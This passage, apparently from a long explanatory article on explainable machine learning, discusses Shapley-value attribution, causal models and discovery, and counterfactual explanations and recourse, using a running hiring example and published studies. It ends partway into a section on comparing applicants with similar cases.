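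This result was almost inevitable because the researchers measured risk by the weighted sum inside the formula, and a feature's marginal value is exactly the amount by which that sum changes when the feature moves to its average. The conditional version gives part of the credit to correlated features with little or no weight, and changing those features barely changes the sum. The experiment shows how much an applicant could lose by following the wrong ranking, but not that applicants could make these changes, since some features, such as age, are beyond their control.

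The goal of the second experiment was to learn about biology. Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by adding noise to the sum of those genes' activity, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that sets most of its weights to zero and tends to keep only one or a few genes from a correlated group. The genes it keeps may not be the ones that mattered. The conditional version, which Chen and colleagues call "true to the data", shares the credit within the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did.

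An elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, gave about the same benefit with marginal Shapley values as conditioning did. It took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. So even in the case chosen to favour conditioning, the better solution may be a different model. The simulation treated the genes' effects as a simple sum, which suits linear models.

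The marginal version suits Nora better because she wants to know how the formula reached 12. The conditional value of −1 might interest an auditor who wants to know whether people with career breaks do worse. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values this way for sensitive features that the builders left out of a model, but note that a simple check of correlations could also find the features that stand in for them.

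### What users can't infer from the numbers

Shapley values show how a gap divides among features, but people often take a positive value to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a value of zero to mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such readings can fail completely. They cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

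Their theorem covers every attribution method that is linear and complete, with the average output over some reference data as the baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave the proof to future work.

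A variation on the company's formula shows how the proof works. Suppose half of the applicants have two years of tenure and half have six, which keeps the average at four. The company still adds the test score, but may now award any number of points for each length of tenure. The marginal Shapley value of Nora's tenure is the points she gets for two years minus the average points applicants get for tenure.

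| Points for 2 years | Points for 3 years | Points for 6 years | Shapley value of Nora's tenure | Effect of a third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | −4 | +2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 | +2 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | −4 | −2 |

The first row is the real formula. The second changes only the points for six years of tenure, which gives Nora's tenure a Shapley value of 0, although a third year would help her as much as before. In the third row the value is −4 again, but a third year would lower her score by two points. By changing the model's output for inputs far from Nora's, one can produce any attribution alongside any behaviour close to hers.

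Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a limit on tests. Suppose a user has to choose between two hypotheses about the model near one case, such as "more tenure raises the score" and "more tenure lowers it", and sees only the attribution. The specificity of the user's test is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of switching to the second when that is true. Both refer to the model on which the test does worst. Then

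specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the test can't do better than guessing. The proof assumes that the family of models is rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks of reasonable size are, and that the reference data include cases some distance away. It doesn't cover linear models. Anyone who knows that the company's formula is linear can divide −4 by Nora's distance from the average, −2, to recover the weight of 2.

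The theorem applies to three tasks in particular: finding out whether the output responds to small changes in a feature, deciding whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better output (a limited form of recourse), and detecting a spurious feature, one that the model ought to ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The plain gradient does solve the first task for small enough changes.

The limit concerns the worst case, so attributions might still work well on models that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. For recourse and spurious features, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

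The theorem is about how little a user can conclude from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim. They also note that people can manipulate attributions while hardly changing a model's predictions.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question first and then run the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether a third year of tenure would help Nora, one enters three years and reads the model's output, which is 14. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that respond to it, with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially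 with the number of features, which limits the method.

### Decisive features with a value of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, and irrelevant otherwise. They found models in which relevant features had a Shapley value of zero and irrelevant features had nonzero values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

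| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. When the first input is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second input is, so only the first is relevant. All four rows are equally likely, and the average output is 0.75. The expected output is 1 if only the first input is known and 1.25 if only the second is known. Adding the first input therefore raises the expected output by 0.25 if it is added before the second and lowers it by 0.25 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0. Adding the second input raises the expected output by 0.5 if it is added before the first and leaves it unchanged if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

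The marginal and conditional versions agree when the inputs are independent, so choosing between them doesn't help. The assumption that all combinations are equally likely, which Huang and Marques-Silva also made in 2023, rarely holds for real data, but it doesn't cause the problem. As in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof, the result depends on outputs far from the case being explained, here the outputs when the first input is 0.

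The Shapley values 0 and 0.25 correctly divide the gap between the output of 1 and the average of 0.75, but someone who used them to decide which input secured the output would pick the wrong input.

The critics have changed their view of what is wrong with Shapley values. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls their use for explanation fundamentally flawed, on the grounds that some sets of features should not count as teams. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges the possible objection that other definitions of these values exist. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé instead blamed the value function and kept Shapley's formula. Their replacement function depends on whether a set of features is enough to guarantee the output.

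If a set of inputs in the example counts as 1 when it guarantees the output and 0 when it doesn't, the first input gets a value of 1 and the second gets 0. This agrees with the logic, but the values add up to 1 whatever the model's output is. They no longer divide the difference between one person's score and the average, such as the two points between Nora's 12 and the average of 14.

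## Causes in the model and causes in the world

When Nora asks what caused her rejection, she may want to know how the program would have responded to different inputs. A clerk can find out by typing in other numbers, and a shorter career break alone would not change the result. But she may also want to know whether the company would have hired her if her life had gone differently. A shorter break might have given her more years in earlier jobs and therefore a higher score. Running the program can't answer this second question, because the answer depends on how breaks affect tenure in the world.

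### Causal models

A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, which computes its value from its direct causes. Anything the model leaves out, such as luck or health, enters through background terms. A causal model for Nora's case could be

tenure = 4.5 − 0.5 × break + personal term

score = 2 × tenure + test

where the personal term averages zero and is unrelated to the break.

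Each equation describes causation in only one direction. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of a student's grade that depends on the hours she studied. A teacher can rearrange the equation to estimate the hours from the grade, but giving her a few extra points won't change how long she studied.

To compute the effect of an intervention, the analyst replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x). P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x in every case.

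### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts questions into three levels. The first is association (seeing), or what we can infer about one thing from observing another. The second is intervention (doing), or what will happen if someone acts. The third is counterfactuals (imagining), or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as what Joe would earn if he had spent one more year in college.

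*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented population in which a drug is correlated with survival, even though giving it to everyone would lower the survival rate. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. If everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the rest, and most of the patients who get it are resistant.

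At the third level, one can ask whether the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. Only about 2% would have, while about 89% of the untreated survivors would have died with it. So the doctors chose well, although the drug does harm on average. No experiment can measure these figures directly, because nobody can go back and treat the same patient differently.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that information from one level almost never determines the answers at the level above. Collecting more data of the same type doesn't help, so the analyst has to add assumptions about what causes what.

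### Nora with a shorter break

Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

1. Abduction uses what happened to work out Nora's background terms. With a three-year break, the equation gives 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 years of tenure plus her personal term. She has 2 years, so the term is −1.
2. Action sets her break to one year.
3. Prediction runs the equations again with the same personal term. Her tenure is 4.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 3, and her score is 2 × 3 + 8 = 14.

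The company would have hired her. If this model is right, the break contributed to her rejection even though the formula never reads it.

But suppose that people take breaks to care for relatives, and that the caring is what shortens their tenure:

break = years of caring

tenure = 4.5 − 0.5 × years of caring + personal term

Setting Nora's break to one year now leaves her three years of caring unchanged. Perhaps she would have filled the extra time with odd jobs that don't count towards tenure. Her tenure stays at 2, her score stays at 12, and the company still rejects her.

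The break always equals the years of caring, so both models produce the same table of breaks, tenures and scores. If the company has no record of caring duties, it cannot tell from the applications which model is right, however many it receives.

| Question | If breaks shorten tenure | If caring causes both |
|---|---|---|
| What do applicants with a three-year break score on average? | 12 | 12 |
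| What would applicants score on average if all of them took a three-year break? | 12 | 14 |
| What would Nora have scored with a one-year break? | 14 | 12 |

An experiment could help with the second row. Suppose a scheme helped randomly chosen people return to work sooner without changing their caring duties. If they then had longer tenure than others, that would be evidence that breaks shorten tenure. The last row would still need an assumption about how the effect varies between people. An average loss of half a year of tenure per year of break could mean that everyone loses half a year, or that half of people lose a full year and the others lose nothing. In the second case, Nora would have scored either 16 or 12.

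### Inputs as causes of the output

Janzing and colleagues avoid these difficulties by counting only the numbers entered into the program as causes. Karimi likewise separates the causal model of the world, which covers questions such as "Why are most successful applicants male?", from the causal model of the program, which covers questions about its weights.

Even questions about the program become harder when the explanation uses larger features than raw inputs such as single pixels. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that existing methods assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the features and the prediction. This assumption fails for interpretable features. For example, a bird's beak shape may be correlated with a plumage colour that the network uses but the researcher hasn't labelled.

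Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, connect questions about causes in the model with questions about causes in the world. They take a causal model of the features and add the program's prediction as a variable. This lets them plot either a feature's total effect on the prediction, including its effects through other features, or only its direct effect. They prove that a partial dependence plot shows the direct effect.

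That is why the partial dependence plot for the break was flat. If breaks shorten tenure, a plot of their total effect slopes down, like the marginal plot. If caring causes both the breaks and the shorter tenure, the total effect plot is flat, like the partial dependence plot.

An explanation can also accurately describe a model but be wrong about the world. Loftus and colleagues simulated graduates whose starting salaries depended on their parents' income and their school's funding, which rose with parental income. With funding held fixed, higher parental income lowered salaries. But the predictions of a random forest trained on the data rose with parental income, even with funding held fixed.

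### When a partial dependence plot shows an effect in the world

The company might want to know whether longer tenure leads to better ratings, rather than just higher scores. Zhao and Hastie noticed that the formula for partial dependence is the same as one that Pearl had devised for estimating causal effects, the back-door adjustment:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = average over people of E[Y | X = x, that person's other features]

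Here Y is the real outcome, and the model's prediction is used as an estimate of its expected value. The model therefore has to predict well, and the other features have to meet Pearl's back-door criterion. None of them may be an effect of X, and together they must block every path that connects X to the outcome through an arrow pointing into X. These paths usually run through a common cause of X and the outcome. If conscientious people stay longer in their jobs and earn better ratings, the company's two points per year of tenure overstate tenure's effect, because conscientiousness isn't among the features.

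Adding features doesn't always help, because a feature that is an effect of two causes can make those causes appear related among people who share its value.

Zhao and Hastie applied partial dependence plots to data about 398 car models. Acceleration is an effect of the other characteristics, such as weight and horsepower, so they could adjust for those. It was strongly correlated with fuel economy, but the plots showed only a small effect, whose direction differed between types of model. Country of origin, by contrast, affects all the other characteristics. American cars had engines more than twice as large on average, so holding engine size fixed removes part of the effect of origin. Zhao and Hastie recommend using these plots to suggest causal hypotheses and then testing them in a careful study.

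### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, bring causes in the world into feature attribution. They keep Shapley's formula but define what a set of features S is worth through an intervention:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(the features in S take this person's values)]

If breaks shorten tenure, setting the break to three years lowers the expected score from 14 to 12. If caring causes both, it changes nothing. The resulting values for Nora are:

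| Assumption | Break | Tenure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks shorten tenure, averaged over all orders | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Breaks shorten tenure, causes always enter first | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Caring causes both | 0 | −4 | +2 |

The first row matches the conditional values and the last matches the marginal ones. The middle row gives the −2 that Rozenfeld assigned to the break. It comes from an asymmetric version, which uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects and so gives more credit to root causes.

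Heskes and colleagues compared the versions on a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, since 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The asymmetric version put most of the weight on the season.

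Heskes and colleagues suggest that the asymmetric version may suit events with a clear order in time, but it is sensitive to mistakes about that order. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. For an output of 1, each input gets a value of 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow from one input to the other, even though the first has no effect on the second, the values change to 0 and 1/2.

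*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference (2025)* concludes from a simulated example that both marginal and conditional values misrepresent the process that generated the data. This is a good reason not to use marginal values to explain the world, but Janzing and colleagues had recommended them only for explaining the program.

For causal Shapley values, Heskes and colleagues also require at least a rough causal order of the features and a judgment about whether features at the same stage influence one another or share a hidden cause. Sarpong and Commey say the conditions for interpreting Shapley values causally are restrictive, and they list hidden common causes as an open problem.

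### Actual causes

A rejected applicant may want to know which facts caused the decision. The simplest test is whether the decision would have been different without them, but this fails when something else would have produced the same result. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, imagines two recruiters, either of whom can reject an applicant. Billy rejects everyone who is religious, and Cindy rejects everyone who isn't. When Billy rejects a religious applicant, religion made no difference by this test, because Cindy would have rejected the applicant if they weren't religious.

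Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that can handle such cases. In Halpern's most recent version, we can change the suspected cause while holding other facts at their actual values. Cindy did not in fact reject the applicant. If we hold that fixed and suppose the applicant is not religious, Billy doesn't reject them either, and they get the job. Religion is therefore an actual cause. The facts held fixed are called the witness.

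The choice of what to hold fixed also matters in Nora's case. If breaks shorten tenure, the fact that she took a three-year break rather than a one-year break is an actual cause of her rejection, but only if her tenure can change along with the break. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to specify which facts it holds fixed and which must be left to follow from their usual causes. He also proves that if no feature affects another, changing one input alone always leads to the same decision as changing the corresponding fact in the person's life. Many methods for finding counterfactual explanations assume that no feature affects another, but this is rarely true.

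Beckers also proposes his own definition, in which an actual cause is part of a minimal set of facts that guarantees the outcome, and the alternative value would not have guaranteed it. Suppose an applicant has eight years of tenure and a test score of 9. Eight years are worth 16 points, enough to get the job whatever the test score. With five years, the applicant would still have got the job, but only because of the test score. By this definition, having eight years rather than five is an actual cause of the offer, although the offer doesn't depend on it. This would be useful to someone deciding whether to prepare for the test. The definitions assume a complete and correct causal model, which Beckers acknowledges is hard to obtain.

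Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, adds that a why-question implies a comparison, so an explanation has to cite a difference between the causes of what happened and those of the alternative. This also applies to comparisons between two real cases, such as Nora and B. Miller found that research on explainable AI had neglected such comparisons.

### Learning causes from data

Causal discovery methods try to infer from data which variables cause which. The result is usually a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every two variables and removes the link between any two that become independent once some of the others are known. It then looks for patterns that reveal the direction of an arrow. For example, tenure and test results are unrelated among all applicants, but because both are causes of the score, a better test result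 goes with shorter tenure among applicants with the same score.

No such pattern shows which way the arrow between break and tenure points. The two are correlated whether breaks shorten tenure or short tenure leads to breaks, and in both cases the break provides no further information about the score once tenure is known. Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class, and independence tests can't distinguish between graphs in the same class.

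The basic methods also rely on two assumptions:

- **No hidden common causes.** If the company didn't record caring duties, PC could mistake their effect for an arrow between break and tenure.
- **Faithfulness.** Variables are independent only because of the structure of the graph, and not because effects happen to cancel out. Suppose each year of break cost half a year of tenure but gave people time to study, which added a point to their test result. The break would then be unrelated to the score despite affecting it in two ways, and a discovery method would conclude that it has no effect.

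Some methods choose between equivalent graphs by assuming more. DirectLiNGAM, for instance, assumes linear relationships and noise that doesn't follow a bell curve.

Researchers mostly test these methods on simulated data, which can make them look better than they are. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards (2026)* discusses NOTEARS, a method that often recovers the whole graph in simulations although the theory guarantees only the equivalence class. A likely reason is that variables later in the causal order tend to have higher variance in common simulations, so sorting them by variance reveals much of the graph.

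*CausalProfiler (2025)* compares three methods on simulated data in two settings. All three did much worse in the harder setting, and their ranking changed. PC came closest to the true graph in that setting, while DirectLiNGAM did badly even though its assumption of linear relationships held.

Real data with known causes are scarce. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery (2026)* lists a few sources, including a network of 11 proteins on which biologists have intervened, and laboratory devices whose variables a computer can set. *FoundCause (2026)*, a model that allows for hidden common causes, was trained entirely on simulated data but tested on data from both of these sources.

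*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) tested tuned causal discovery methods on financial records. The methods did no better than simple pairwise correlations, or did worse, depending on how the candidate pairs of cause and effect were ranked. The data had extreme values and variables that drifted over time, and 40 of the 71 actions studied were too rare to reveal an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation.

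These errors can carry over into explanations. *Causal SHAP (2025)* uses PC to learn a graph and then computes attributions from it. The attribution for Nora's break would depend on the direction of an arrow, which PC can't determine from the company's records.

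## Counterfactual explanations and recourse

Even if nobody knows whether breaks shorten tenure, Nora can use a counterfactual explanation to find out what would have got her past the company's threshold. Either a third year of tenure or a test result of 10 instead of 8 would have been enough.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving counterfactual explanations to everyone who receives an automated decision. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and argued that none of this requires understanding the program's internal logic.

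### Finding the closest input

Where training adjusts a model's weights, Wachter and colleagues keep them fixed and adjust the input. Starting from a person's input x, a computer looks for the input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the new input, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the two inputs. A larger λ gives more weight to reaching the desired output relative to staying close to x. The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

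For Nora, y′ is 14. Suppose that each one-year change in tenure and each one-point change in the test result adds 1 to the distance. With λ = 1, the best input has 2.875 years of tenure and a model score of 13.75. With λ = 10, it has 2.9875 years and a model score of 13.975. As λ grows, the best input approaches three years of tenure, with the test result unchanged.

Other distance measures give other answers. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of its values from their own median:

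d(x, x′) = sum over features of |change in the feature| / MAD of the feature

In the company's four records, the MAD is 1 for both tenure and test, so this measure also leads to three years of tenure. If the test results were three times as spread out, two test points would count as only 2/3, which is less than the 1 that a year of tenure counts as.

| Distance measure | Nora's closest counterfactual |
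|---|---|
| Absolute changes, MAD of 1 for both features | Tenure 3, test 8 |
| Absolute changes, MAD of 3 for the test | Tenure 2, test 10 |
| Squared changes, without dividing | Tenure 2.8, test 8.4 |

Minimising the sum of squared changes tends to produce small adjustments to many features, while minimising the sum of absolute changes tends to alter only a few. A short distance doesn't always mean little effort, since Nora might gain two test points in a month of study but would have to work another year to add a year of tenure.

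Wachter and colleagues tried several measures of change on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, they looked for changes that would produce an average prediction. When they measured squared changes, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed one of 8.4, far above the usual maximum of 4. When they measured absolute changes divided by the median absolute deviation, the student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

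### Requirements beyond closeness

The closest input may not describe a possible person. In the law school data, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, then kept the closer result. In another example, they limited each feature to the range found in the training data. These limits still allow unrealistic combinations of values, so some methods consider only inputs that resemble many real cases.

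People also need options they can act on. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes earlier work by Ustun and colleagues that excludes impossible advice, such as becoming younger, and measures each change by its burden on the person instead of by distance. Starting the search from different random inputs and keeping several of the solutions can give people a choice.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, add that an explanation shouldn't contain unnecessary changes. Three years of tenure and a test result of 9 would get Nora hired, but the tenure alone would be enough, so the combination doesn't count. They also suggest replacing a feature with a default value instead of trying every value. If the default is the average, replacing Nora's tenure raises her score to 16, while replacing her test result lowers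 it to 10. Only tenure then explains the rejection, and a better test result is no longer listed as an option.

The search method depends on the model and the requirements. Gradients can guide the search through a neural network. Integer programming can handle a mixture of numeric and yes-or-no features, and some logical solvers can guarantee how close the result is to the nearest counterfactual. Genetic algorithms repeatedly alter a set of candidates and keep the best, using only the model's outputs. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing recourse methods, uses several measures because the goals conflict. For example, the solution for Nora that minimizes squared change is closer by that measure than three years of tenure, but it changes two features instead of one.

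### Advice that accounts for causes

A counterfactual explanation describes a different input, while recourse is an action that a person can take. Karimi and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. A lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. If only one input changes, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, so the applicant qualifies with a salary $15,000 lower than the counterfactual explanation gives.

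Advice can also fail completely. In their other example, a model recommends planting rice at a higher altitude, but moving uphill also lowers the temperature, so the predicted harvest may not improve.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search over interventions instead of inputs:

minimise cost(A), subject to the decision changing after do(A)

A is a set of actions. The three-step counterfactual calculation predicts a person's features after those actions, keeping the person's background terms fixed.

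Among the company's applicants, tenure and test results are unrelated, so the simple advice may well work for Nora. But if each year of work also taught her enough to gain a test point, she would need only eight months. If she instead forgot enough each year to lose a test point, a year of work would bring her to only 2 × 3 + 7 = 13, and she would need two years.

The drawback is that this requires a causal model. Wachter and colleagues avoid one partly because people can also use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes. If a clerk entered two years of tenure instead of three, correcting the entry wouldn't change Nora's test result, so treating the features as independent is reasonable for checking records, though not for planning a career.

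### Changing the decision or the outcome

Some actions change a model's prediction without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that uses symptoms to predict whether visitors have Covid. A visitor could get in by taking cough drops, but would be just as infectious. Ordinary causal recourse may recommend the cough drops because it accounts for how the features affect one another but is designed only to change the decision.

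Improvement-focused recourse changes the condition that the action has to meet:

causal recourse: P(favourable decision | the person's features, do(action)) ≥ t

improvement-focused recourse: P(favourable real outcome | the person's features, do(action)) ≥ t

In both cases, the method looks for the easiest action that reaches the required probability t. Applying the second condition takes even more knowledge, because the causal model must also include the real outcome.

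The company's formula predicts managers' ratings. If experience makes people better at the job, a third year of work would raise both Nora's score and her likely rating. But if time in a job predicts ratings only because conscientious people stay longer, the extra year would get her hired without making her better at the work.

König and colleagues argue that a company commits itself to wrong predictions if it guarantees success to people who follow advice that doesn't improve the outcome being predicted. If it gives no guarantee, people may make the effort for nothing. Any accurate model, by contrast, should recognise a real improvement. Another solution is to make the model rely less on features that are easy to manipulate, but this can make it less accurate.

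This is a good argument if the target is worth improving. König and colleagues acknowledge that gaming a predictor may be justified when its task is morally questionable. If managers at Nora's company gave better ratings to people who never disagreed with them, the improvement-focused advice for her could be to become more agreeable.

### Whether recourse survives retraining

By the time Nora has another year of tenure, the company may have replaced its formula. The closest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to such a change because it barely reaches the threshold. If a new formula lowered every score by a tenth of a point, someone who had followed the advice and reached exactly 14 would fail.

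In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested how often counterfactuals remain valid after a model changes. They trained neural networks on four datasets, found counterfactuals for rejected cases, and checked them against 1,000 changed models per dataset. The eight kinds of change included new training data, different random starting weights and different network designs. They compared the method of Wachter and colleagues with methods designed to withstand such changes. These included BetaRCE, which tests candidate counterfactuals on a sample of retrained models, and RobX, which moves counterfactuals towards training cases around which the model's output is stable.

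| Dataset | Wachter: still valid (distance) | BetaRCE: still valid (distance) | Strict RobX: still valid (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 68% (1.16) | 97% (1.86) | 100% (2.62) |
| Diabetes | 59% (0.45) | 99% (1.13) | 100% (2.32) |
| Wine quality | 60% (0.31) | 97% (0.53) | 100% (1.30) |
| Home equity credit | 52% (0.44) | 98% (0.92) | 100% (1.37) |

On the credit data, which come closest to Nora's situation, the ordinary counterfactuals failed almost half the time. Strict RobX almost eliminated these failures, but it required changes two to five times as large.

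Formal guarantees helped only against the changes they covered. One method, APΔS, guarantees that a counterfactual will probably remain valid after small changes to the network's weights. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after such changes, but only 11% did after retraining from new starting weights. Kostrzewa and Zięba found that the small changes altered about 1% of a model's predictions on average, compared with nearly 5% for retraining on resampled data.

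Robust advice may also burden minorities more. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, ran 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets. More robust methods generally moved people towards inputs where favourable outcomes are common in the data, which usually reflect the behaviour of the majority. In hiring, that could mean a formal degree and an uninterrupted career. In most of the datasets with group information, higher survival rates coincided with larger differences between groups in the burden of rejection and recourse.

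Ganesh and colleagues want companies to share the effort. A company could train several equally accurate models and deploy the one that accepts the most people who followed earlier advice. If each new model has a probability p of accepting a particular person, the probability that at least one of k independently chosen models does is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.6 and three models, this is about 94%. However, the company can deploy only one model for everyone, and the one that accepts Nora may reject somebody else who did as advised. Choosing among models also doesn't help Nora if she applies to another company. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models helped most when the original survival rate was neither very low nor very high.

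Recourse can even fail because people act on it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that looks for software engineers with a lot of activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If rejected applicants use tools that generate activity automatically, activity stops being a sign of skill, and a retrained model will give it no weight.

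In their college admissions simulation, based on real data, a third of the retraining data came from people who had followed the advice. After retraining, acceptance fell by nearly 80% among people who had followed ordinary counterfactual or causal advice. It didn't change among those who had followed improvement-focused advice, in this or any other setting they tested. The researchers had deliberately made signs of ability easier to change than its causes, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary advice would fail this badly.

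Acting on a real cause can also fail. In another of their examples, 55% of degree holders are qualified. The rejected applicants have no degree and tend to be less able to work independently, so only 18% of them would be qualified after getting one. If these new graduates make up a fifth of the new data, the proportion of qualified degree holders falls below half, and the updated model rejects all degree holders.

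Advice can stop working even if the model never changes. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) point out that features such as income may drift while a person carries out the advice. They prove that for any fixed safety margin, some trend will eventually make the advice fail. Recalculating the advice later doesn't solve the problem, because the new action takes time too. Their method forecasts the person's future features and chooses an action for those, so it depends on a good forecast.

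### Adversarial examples

The search for a counterfactual can also produce an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a model give the wrong output. For example, changing an image's pixels by amounts too small to notice can make a network assign it to a completely different class. Wachter and colleagues observe that finding the smallest such change is the same mathematical problem as finding the closest counterfactual.

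They distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial attacks partly by the distance measure, since attacks usually change many pixels slightly, while a useful explanation changes few features. They add that the altered images seem to lie just outside the range of real images, so a counterfactual needs to be possible as well as close to the original input.

Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, distinguishes adversarial examples from other counterfactuals by whether the real property that the model is meant to predict also changes. An adversarial example changes the prediction but not that property. For example, an altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, even if the network now labels it a cat.

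The two criteria can disagree. A Covid patient who has taken cough drops is a realistic case, but the changed prediction is still wrong. Freiesleben's criterion seems better for detecting deception, though it is harder to apply to hiring because nobody can observe the rating Nora would have earned with another year of experience, whereas people can see whether a picture still shows a dog.

### What a counterfactual leaves out

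Counterfactuals don't show how much each feature contributed. Nora's Shapley values are +2 for the test and −4 for tenure, so the test helped her. But the counterfactual that she could have got the job with a test result of 10 might suggest that her test went badly.

Attributions have the opposite weakness. An applicant with one year of tenure and a test result of 5 scores 7. Compared with the average applicant, tenure accounts for −6 points and the test for −1. Raising tenure to the average would bring the score to just 13, and raising the test result to the average as well would bring it to 14, so the test matters too, even though the attributions make it look as if only tenure does. Fernández-Loría and colleagues conclude that importance weights can't show which changes would reverse a decision.

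A few counterfactuals also reveal little about the rule as a whole. If the company hired everyone with at least three years of tenure or a test result of at least 10, Nora would receive the same two explanations. In the law school example, the explanations for both Black students included a change of race, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on it. The explanations for the three white students didn't mention race, although the same network produced their predictions. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual can be evidence that a protected characteristic affected a decision, but an explanation that omits the characteristic doesn't show that it was irrelevant. They expect statistical analysis of many decisions to be better at uncovering systematic bias.

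A counterfactual also cannot show whether the rule is justified. If Nora learns that a third year of tenure would have got her the job, she still does not know whether a year of tenure should be worth two test points.

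## Similar cases and prototypes

A counterfactual explanation compares Nora with an applicant that a computer made up. She can also compare herself with real applicants to see how the company treated people like her, but someone first has to decide which applicants count as similar.

| Applicant | Tenure | Test | Break | Score | Decision | Distance from Nora (tenure, test) | Distance from Nora (tenure, test, break) |
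|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 2 | 8 | 3 | 12 | Rejected | – | – |
| Aron | 3 | 8 | 0 | 14 | Hired | 1 | 3.2 |
| Mira | 2 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Rejected | 2 | 2 |

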